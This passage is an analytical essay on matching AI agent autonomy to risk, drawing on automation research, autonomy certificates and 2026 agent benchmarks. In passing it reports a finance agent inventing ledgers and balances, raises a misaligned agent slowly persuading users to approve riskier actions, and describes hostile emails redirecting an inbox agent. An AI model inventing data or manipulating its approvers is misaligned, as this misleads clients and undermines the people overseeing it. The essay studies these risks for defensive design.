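The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments in areas such as aviation and process control. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more within one of the four stages from acquiring information to acting, or took over later stages. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by performance. They then measured how closely the two rankings matched using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

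| As automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance improves | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown gets worse | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation declines | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload falls | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, not by how much. A tau of −0.34 doesn't mean that people did 34% worse.

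The trade-off was stronger when a machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that covered this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is less reliable than its size suggests.

Most participants were students in simulations, so the effect might not apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this in 2019 with crews in a simulated nuclear control room. More automated versions of a system for running procedures didn't make the crews worse at handling a fault, and one measure of their awareness improved.

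Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that the experiment had tested something other than the lumberjack effect. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation meant to help the crews kept working. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each group. Their objection about the valve is convincing, since help that still works may well make a fault easier to handle. They concede that nobody has settled whether the lumberjack effect occurs in complex workplaces.

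Most of this research concerns automation without language models, so it is relevant to rules as well as agents. Replacing an agent with rules makes a component more predictable, but it doesn't keep staff practised at the work. The shop's rules decide 9,000 refund requests a year, so clerks rarely see an ordinary one. If the rules broke down, the clerks would at least have recent experience from handling the 1,000 unclear cases. A shop that automated those as well would save €5,000 a year but might have nobody left who could take over.

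### Whether more automation has to mean less control

Sheridan and Verplank introduced the ten-level scale of automation in 1978. Shneiderman objects that, on this scale, more automation always means less human control. He proposes measuring automation and human control separately, and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both. Surgical robots, for example, automate a great deal while letting surgeons make more precise incisions.

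Shneiderman allows exceptions. An airbag must open before anyone could intervene, so it needs high automation, low human control and extremely careful testing. People can also have too much control, so aircraft prevent pilots from using reverse thrust until a sensor in the landing gear shows the plane is on the ground.

Bradshaw and colleagues, whom Shneiderman quotes, went further in 2013, writing that designers had "succumbed to myths of autonomy". Johnson and colleagues proposed coactive design, which Kaber (2019) summarises in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*. Instead of choosing a level of automation, designers decide what to automate by examining how the person and the machine depend on each other. Shneiderman also dislikes a single scale, but he rejects these critics' description of computers as teammates, partly because he wants people to remain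 clearly responsible.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments can predict performance in complex systems at all, because their behaviour emerges from many interactions. They prefer an inductive approach, which builds general design principles from particular findings.

Wickens (2017) defends the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others answers some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Kaber says these changes are meant to explain sudden jumps in how people respond from one level to the next. One such jump could occur at the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, and a designer can use that boundary without believing that all ten levels are evenly spaced.

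The two sides partly answer different questions. The meta-analysis describes what tended to happen with the systems researchers tested, while Shneiderman describes what a well-designed system could achieve. They would still disagree about whether better design can eliminate the harm a failure causes. NASA slides defending the trade-off suggest that better design can at least reduce this harm by showing operators what the automation is doing. But the meta-analysis found no clear benefit from better displays, though it had little statistical power to detect one, and the newer interface for checking agents improved speed and confidence but not accuracy.

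Shneiderman is more convincing about control that doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem. The shop's payment script is highly automated, but staff can set its daily cap, hold its transfers until the evening and turn it off. Those controls work even if nobody looks closely at a typical refund.

### Raising an agent's autonomy

An assignment that was right when the shop opened may be wrong a year later, because models, customers and fraudsters all change. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) suggests that small and medium-sized companies start with an agent that only reads and drafts, then let it prepare actions for a person to approve, and later let it handle standard cases alone while escalating every deviation. The paper describes the last stage as suitable "after stable metrics and governance", but it presents no new data and doesn't say how stable the metrics should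 be.

How often people overrule an agent can be a misleading measure of its reliability. Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are harmful and reviewers catch 13.6% of those. They will reject fewer than one proposal in 100, and the agent will look more than 99% reliable when it is 95% reliable. A company might then remove the reviewers because they rarely object.

The shop could measure the agent and the clerk separately. To test the agent, it could have an eligibility agent decide a random sample of requests without acting on them, while a clerk decides the same requests without seeing the agent's answers. The agent breaks even at about 148 errors in 10,000 requests. By the 3/N rule, about 200 requests without an error would support an error rate below that. With one error, the shop would need about 320 requests. To test the clerk, the shop could occasionally insert a case with a known mistake,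 as in Anthropic's experiment, and make sure no money moves.

The shop can learn little about fraud from such a trial, because customers have no reason to attack an agent that can't yet pay them. The shop should therefore give the agent more autonomy over small refunds first and keep the daily cap.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a more formal procedure for agents that many organisations use. An outside body would certify the highest autonomy level, on their five-level scale, at which an agent may operate. To obtain a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate, which other developers and other agents could then read.

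A certificate applies only to a particular model, set of instructions, set of tools and environment. If the developer adds a tool that can change a database, the certificate has to be renewed, though a minor update might get a quicker review. Retesting after a change is sensible even without certificates. For example, the refund shop should repeat its tests whenever a supplier updates the model behind its evidence agent.

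Certificates could also help when a developer combines agents. If every agent works alone at level 5, they may communicate little with each other, and Feng and colleagues warn that such a system may be difficult to steer, debug and audit.

One proposed way to work out an agent's level is to give it a set of tasks with no human help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, a person gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeds. But an agent can fail alone either because its developer made it wait for approval or because it isn't very good, so a weak agent could get a low level without having anything that makes it stop and ask. Testers would also need to check that the agent pauses before a consequential action it is able to carry out.

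A certificate also can't show how the user will behave. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none. They ask how to prevent a misaligned agent from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, but don't answer the question.

### Lowering autonomy during work

An agent's autonomy should be quicker to lower than to raise, since waiting for conclusive evidence of a problem lets the harm continue. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, stops if its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, and a person has to take over the approvals. If nobody is present, the process ends. The shop could return its evidence agent to full review after a model update, an unexplained rise in refunds, or several test cases with missed errors.

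But a sudden change in the level of automation also has drawbacks. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg note that people can find it stressful to take over from highly autonomous automation without support. In their proposed design, the person and the automation work in parallel. For example, one handles goals while the other handles plans. When the automation can no longer manage alone, it consults the person instead of handing over the controls.

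The person taking over has to find out what the agent has done and what it was about to do. If the evidence agent stops halfway through a case and the delivery record is missing, a clerk may not know whether the record doesn't exist or the agent hadn't looked for it yet. Code could compile a short handover note from the log, listing the searches that the agent completed and those that failed.

Operators' skills may also have faded. Kaber describes this problem in cars, where drivers rely on automation for minor hazards but must still take over for serious ones. Automation can make driving less safe if drivers' ability to handle moderate hazards declines faster than engineers can automate the response to them.

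Finally, someone needs enough time to do the work. The evidence agent replaces about 600 hours of searching a year, or more than an hour and a half a day. If the shop has already cut those hours from the clerk's contract, returning the work to the clerk will either delay refunds or encourage the clerk to approve cases without checking them. The shop could occasionally have the clerk gather evidence by hand, which would keep the clerk in practice and show how long a full day's work would take without the agent.

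## What fixed rules cost, and when agents do better

Using an agent has costs, such as keeping a clerk in practice, but so does using rules. The fourth premise of the argument for matching autonomy to risk is that a designer gives up little by using rules in a high-risk component. The premise holds in the refund shop, which gives up only €1,000 a year by using rules for payments, though it would give up €18,000 of clerk time by using them to gather evidence. In other systems the premise can fail because rules handle the work badly or nobody can write them.

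### Building a workflow before anyone asks for it

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for fixed workflows. It argues that when an agent plans and acts within seconds of a request, it skips the design work, testing and staged release that make ordinary software dependable, so its users in effect get an improvised prototype every time.

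In one example, a user asks an assistant to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended in a recent email. An agent with access to the inbox and a booking tool usually succeeds. But it may pick the wrong Bob or confuse the dates in a long thread, and a hostile email it reads during the search may redirect it. Defences such as CaMeL prevent some of these failures by writing a plan before reading the inbox, but this means planning without knowing everything the task will need. If Bob's email links to a document with the real details, the plan may not allow the agent to open it.

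An engineering team with more time might redesign the task. A model would check each incoming email for a recommendation and extract the place, the dates and the link. If the link led to a trusted booking site, the email program would show a "Book this Recommendation" button, and the booking code would run only after the user clicked it. Nothing would search the inbox any more, so a hostile email could at worst produce a misplaced button, though the model might still extract the wrong dates.

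The proposed AI Workflow Store would hold many such workflows. A team of software-engineering agents would build and test them, and each user's own agent would find and run the right one. The proposal depends on two hypotheses: that AI-driven engineering, given enough time and computing power, can produce workflows that are more reliable and secure than improvised actions, and that users' requests are similar enough to spread the cost of each workflow over many of them. A workflow that cost $2,000 to build would add two cents to each booking if it served 100,000 bookings, but $100 if it served 20.

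Geambasu and colleagues offer no measurements for either hypothesis, and they concede that robustness and generality are "fundamentally at odds". A single tested program is robust but handles few requests, while an agent following written instructions can handle many requests with very few guarantees. When no workflow matches a request, the user can wait, accept a refusal, or let an agent improvise while the engineering agents build a workflow for next time. The improvising agent protects the user no better than an ordinary agent would, so the most unusual requests are handled with the least testing.

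### Code that runs the steps, with a model inside them

A more modest proposal leaves the model free within each step. In *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program handles the loops, branches and stopping conditions, and calls a model only where the task needs judgement. Suppose the task is to fetch eight web pages, summarise each and write a report. An agent in charge of the sequence might fetch a page twice, skip one or stop early, while a short loop in the program would fetch each page once.

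The program can also contain open-ended work. For example, a search for security flaws could run in a loop where the model chooses each step and the code limits the number of steps.

Qi and colleagues argue that a stronger model can't remove the underlying problem, because each decision about what to do next has some chance of being wrong and a long task requires many of them. If a model chose correctly 99% of the time and every wrong choice ruined the task, it would complete 86% of 15-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The assumption that every wrong choice ruins the task is doubtful, because an agent that notices it has skipped a page, for example, can go back.

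Qi and colleagues' agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks in three areas of OSWorld, a benchmark for operating a computer, in at most 15 steps. The same model scored 72.1% on a public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. The difference is large, but the conditions were not matched, and Qi and colleagues built their agent for those three areas. They also accept that a model may be the better choice to direct exploratory work with no known structure.

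### Cases the rules' authors did not foresee

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and 400 of the refund shop's customers ask for their €60 back on the same day. The refunds total €24,000. The shop's payment limit and eligibility rules both work as intended, but the limit stops payments at €5,000 a day. Worse, the rules reject everyone whose kettle arrived more than 30 days ago, including people with dangerous kettles.

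An agent that read the recall notice might sort this out in minutes, but it might also act on a forged notice and pay €24,000 to fraudsters. Having a person confirm the recall and raise the limit is safer. Staff should therefore be able to override the rules, but not so often that they stop asking why each override is needed.

Rules also need upkeep. Suppose the shop changes its refund policy 12 times a year, and each change takes an engineer four hours at €60 an hour. That adds €2,880 to the €8,900 a year that the eligibility rules already cost in errors and clerk time, for a total of €11,780. The agent's errors would cost €12,000, so the advantage of rules shrinks from €3,100 to €220. However, the agent needs upkeep too. Someone can edit its instructions in minutes, but should then retest it. Having a clerk check 200 decisions at two minutes each would cost €200 per change, not much less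 than the engineer's €240.

There is less evidence than one might expect that agents reduce upkeep by adapting when a website or form changes. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared scripted automation with an autonomous agent on a medical laboratory's web portal, but the portal's interface stayed the same, so the study couldn't test whether the agent adapted better. Even so, the agent's recall, the share of relevant items it found, changed from 93% to 100% between two rounds a week apart.

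Some designers use agents for new cases and rules for familiar ones. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes this for computer operations, where ordinary workflow software can't handle new kinds of incidents. An agent investigates the new incident, and if it succeeds, its path becomes a deterministic workflow for similar incidents. This avoids paying a model to rediscover the same solution. But a fix that worked once may have worked by luck, and the workflow would repeat it in cases where it does harm. The agent also has the most freedom the first time, before anyone has tested a fix. In a high-risk system, it could investigate with read-only access and leave the repair to a person.

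### When nobody can write the rule

A more serious objection is that the riskiest component may have no adequate rule. A self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians who are crouching, pushing a bicycle, carrying an umbrella or half hidden behind a van, and no engineer can write rules that find all of them in a camera image. A learned model does far better, and people would die if a designer insisted on rules because the risk was high.

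This refutes the advice to use rules wherever risk is high, but it doesn't show that the car needs an agent. Recognition can be a step in which a model receives an image and returns the positions of the people in it, with no way to skip the braking check. The central argument still holds in its more careful form, that a model should decide less for itself as risk rises.

The model's mistakes can still kill people. A separate gate with its own radar can catch some of them, but it can't predict that a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. For such a component, most of the safety has to come from improving and testing the model, and the choice between rules and agents adds little.

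Some high-risk tasks need a component that chooses its own steps. Suppose a hospital's computers fail in an unfamiliar way. Each check depends on what the last one found, so a fixed checklist may end without an answer while patients wait. If that delay would hurt more people than an agent's mistakes, the agent's added harm ΔH in the inequality V > ΔH + C is negative. The designer can still restrict what the agent can change, for example by letting it read every log but requiring an engineer's approval before it restarts a server.

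### Pipelines and agents in software repair

Researchers have compared fixed pipelines and agents most often on software repair. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether the task needed agents at all. Their pipeline narrows down the location of a reported bug to files, then functions, then lines. A model writes several possible fixes, and tests help to select one, but the model never decides which step comes next. The pipeline fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite (32%) at $0.70 each, the best result of any open-source system at the time.

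Agents have since overtaken it. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, classified the designs that developers had submitted by July 2025. These are four of their groups on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that human reviewers had checked:

| Design | Entries | Median score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, no agents | 14 | 24.7% | 50.8% |
| Fixed steps, one agent inside a step | 4 | 53.7% | 68.2% |
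| Fixed steps, several agents inside them | 5 | 63.4% | 75.2% |
| One agent that chooses all its steps | 31 | 54.2% | 73.2% |

The 50.8% score is from a later version of Agentless. The highest score on the leaderboard came from a system that ran agents inside a fixed sequence of steps, just ahead of the best agent that chose its own steps. We can't tell from the table how much the design contributed, because the entries used different models and the leading ones used the newest. Martinez and Franch found no single design that consistently did best.

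By late 2026, benchmarks of this kind were close to saturation, according to *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper instead tested agents on 100 software projects containing 4,068 known bugs, without giving them any bug reports. A pipeline like Agentless can't begin this task because it needs a bug report. Agents can attempt it, but the best one fixed only 4.7% of the bugs.

Lieret and colleagues also show that dividing up the work can help a strong model. On 20 of the projects, they told the best model which lines contained the bugs. It fixed 19.2% of the bugs when it handled all of a project's bugs in one run, and 39.2% when it had a separate run for each. All the systems they tested were agents, so they didn't measure how well a pipeline would do with the same hints.

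### Comparisons that change several things at once

Some of the largest reported gains from structured workflows outside software repair are hard to interpret. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that turn a request for, say, a steel frame into a structural model, analyse it and write a report. Nine language models completed an average of 22.0% of runs with only generic guidance and 82.9% with StructureClaw's full set of specialised guidance and checks, and every model improved.

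But a model chooses the next action in both versions, so this doesn't compare rules with agents. The two versions also differed in how they routed requests, what information they gave the model about structures, which outputs they expected and how they validated them. Qin and colleagues say they can't attribute the gain to any one of these differences. A side comparison may be more informative than their other results. A general-purpose agent with the same engineering tools succeeded in 96.7% of runs, against 97.3% for StructureClaw with the same model, but took almost twice as long. For that model, good tools and guidance seem to have mattered more than the software that organised the steps.

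Customs classification seems well suited to rules because the law sets them out. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with six fixed stages that follow the structure of the tariff, with a model working inside the stages. The system gave the expected four-digit code for 75.0% of 632 products and the expected six-digit code for 64.2%. Its real accuracy is probably higher, because an expert who reviewed the 226 six-digit disagreements found the system clearly wrong in 34, while many of the others involved doubtful labels or cases where professionals might disagree.

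Zhang and colleagues didn't test an agent with the same model, so their study can't show that fixing the sequence helped. However, the system's errors show where a fixed sequence stops helping. In 102 of the 158 four-digit errors, the expected heading reached the shortlist, but a model ranked another one above it. For example, the system classified plastic filament for 3D printers by its material, but the tariff classifies it by its form. The workflow had a stage for applying such legal rules, but a model still had to apply them.

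Judging by its wording, one finance benchmark seems to test autonomy directly. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) gave an agent 12 office tasks, such as summarising a client's net worth, in "high-autonomy" and "low-autonomy" versions. The agent passed 49.0% of the checkpoints in the high-autonomy versions and 69.4% in the low-autonomy ones. It completed two high-autonomy tasks and four low-autonomy tasks, and the cost was about the same for both versions.

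Autonomy here means how brief the instructions were. The low-autonomy versions specified file locations and formats, but the same agent, running on GPT-4o, chose its own steps in both versions. The result is therefore evidence that clear instructions help. But they made no difference on tasks that involved messaging colleagues or coordinating several systems, where the agent passed about 35% of checkpoints with either version.

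### Holding the model constant

Several studies from the second half of 2026 kept the model the same and changed how much structure surrounded it. *STAGE* (2026) tested a system with deterministic control on five customer-service and banking workflows. In all 18 comparisons, the same model succeeded more often with the added structure, both in single runs and across repeated runs. Success across repeated runs rose by 7.5 to 16 percentage points on one fairly easy workflow, and by 30 to 60 points on a telecoms workflow that needed more coordination. The system also limited what the model could see at each step, so control flow may not explain the whole gain.

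Structure seems to help most with consistency. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) compared workflows written as instructions for an agent with the same workflows compiled into a program. In a single run, the text version passed about 51% of cases and the compiled version about 88%. The text version passed 16% of cases in all ten repeated runs, and the compiled version passed 72%. The ten-run figures matter more for a component that repeats the same job thousands of times.

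The benefit depends on the model. *One Step at a Time* (2026) gave models a process one step at a time instead of all at once. All four models almost stopped giving answers that weren't grounded in the process. Only the smallest also became more accurate, while the strongest could already follow the whole process from its instructions. The method corrected mistakes in following the process but not mistakes of judgement, and it prevented the models from looking ahead to later steps.

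In *OOPMAS* (2026), the better design depended on the model. OOPMAS writes new agents for every query, while the competing system finds one workflow in advance and reuses it. With a small model, GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow scored 65.4% and OOPMAS 51.0%, because the small model wrote unreliable code. With GPT-5.2, OOPMAS scored 92.4% and beat the fixed workflow by about 27 points. The developers of OOPMAS ran this comparison on a mix of task types, which puts any single workflow at a disadvantage, so the lead may be smaller in a refund system, which handles one kind of task.

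Fixed workflows can be cheaper than agents, but adding checks and retries can erase the saving. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a fixed workflow with an agent that had the same model and tools, and found that the agent had higher computing costs, an "agentic tax." But STAGE cost more than its less structured baseline in most cases, and delivering one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as giving the whole process at once. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), which matched classical texts with their translations, an agent cost 1.8 times as much as a single model call. Auditing the agent's work raised this to 5.2 times, without a clear added benefit.

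### What average success leaves out

These studies mostly measure how often a system succeeds, how much it costs and how much its results vary. A designer who assigns control by risk also needs to know how often it makes severe mistakes, because a system can succeed more often and still make more of them. Suppose a workflow completes 85% of 10,000 tasks and passes the other 1,500 to a clerk at €5 each, for a total of €7,500. An agent completes 95%, passes 490 to the clerk and makes ten mistakes that cost €5,000 each. The agent's success rate is ten points higher, but the tasks it fails to complete cost €52,450.

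The benchmarks are also too small to rule out such mistakes. StructureClaw's main test ran each model 150 times. Even if none of those runs had contained a severe error, the 3/N rule would only have ruled out an error rate above 2%, which is 40 times the 0.05% assumed for the payment agent.

Scores can also hide differences in severity. When Milsom's agent couldn't open the files it needed, it sometimes invented ledgers or account balances and carried on. An invented balance is much worse for a client than an unfinished report, but both count as failed checkpoints. Detailed instructions sharply reduced the inventions, which may be a more important result than the rise in the average score. The effects of a wrong tariff code can also range from changing the duty by a few cents to letting goods avoid export controls.

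StructureClaw comes closer to what a designer needs, because some of its tests count not acting as the correct response. The agents correctly held back from running an analysis in 97.9% of cases where the request was incomplete, contradictory or impossible. Qin and colleagues ran these tests only with the full set of guidance and checks, so the result doesn't show how much the guidance and checks contributed.

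Evidence about consistency still helps in assigning control, because predictable failures are easier to route to a person. But a workflow may be consistently wrong about something serious. To compare designs by risk, researchers would have to test each system on the cases most likely to cause harm and record the worst thing it did.

### Whether stronger models weaken the case for rules

As models improve, average accuracy becomes a weaker reason to use fixed rules. In *OOPMAS*, a fixed workflow led with a weaker model but fell far behind with a stronger one. In *One Step at a Time*, the strongest model no longer needed external control to be accurate. In the scaling study of agent teams, adding agents likewise generally stopped helping once a single agent was good enough.

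For the refund shop, this could change the choice between rules and an agent for the eligibility component. If a new model made 100 errors a year instead of 200, its errors would cost €6,000, compared with €8,900 for the rules and the clerk. The agent would then be worth using if its controls cost less than €2,900 a year.

It would hardly affect payments, because a more intelligent component adds almost no value where there is almost nothing to decide. Even a perfect payment agent would save only €1,500 a year, made up of €1,000 of clerk time and the €500 that the script is expected to lose through bugs. To be worthwhile, its controls would have to cost less than that, and those for the evidence agent cost €5,000.

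More accurate models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack, as the public competition mentioned earlier showed. The payment script is protected because it never receives the customer's message, and better models won't make that protection less useful.

A more accurate model isn't necessarily more accountable. An importer who challenges a customs decision needs to know which legal note it rests on, even if the decision was right, so the tariff workflow quotes the relevant notes. *One Step at a Time* similarly argues that an organisation using the strongest model still needs visibility into the process. Where the law or a customer can demand reasons, a designer may want fixed steps around a model even if it would perform just as well without them.

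Stronger models should also make rules quicker to write. An agent could write the kettle-recall rule in minutes, and an engineer could review it before it handled any money. The AI Workflow Store relies on this, and so does LLM-as-Code, where a model can rewrite a faulty function but the program adopts the new version only if it passes its tests. Those tests then become the weak point, since, as Geambasu and colleagues note, an automated security test is only as good as the attacks it can generate or find. The model that wrote a rule should not write all of its tests, because it could miss the same problems in both.
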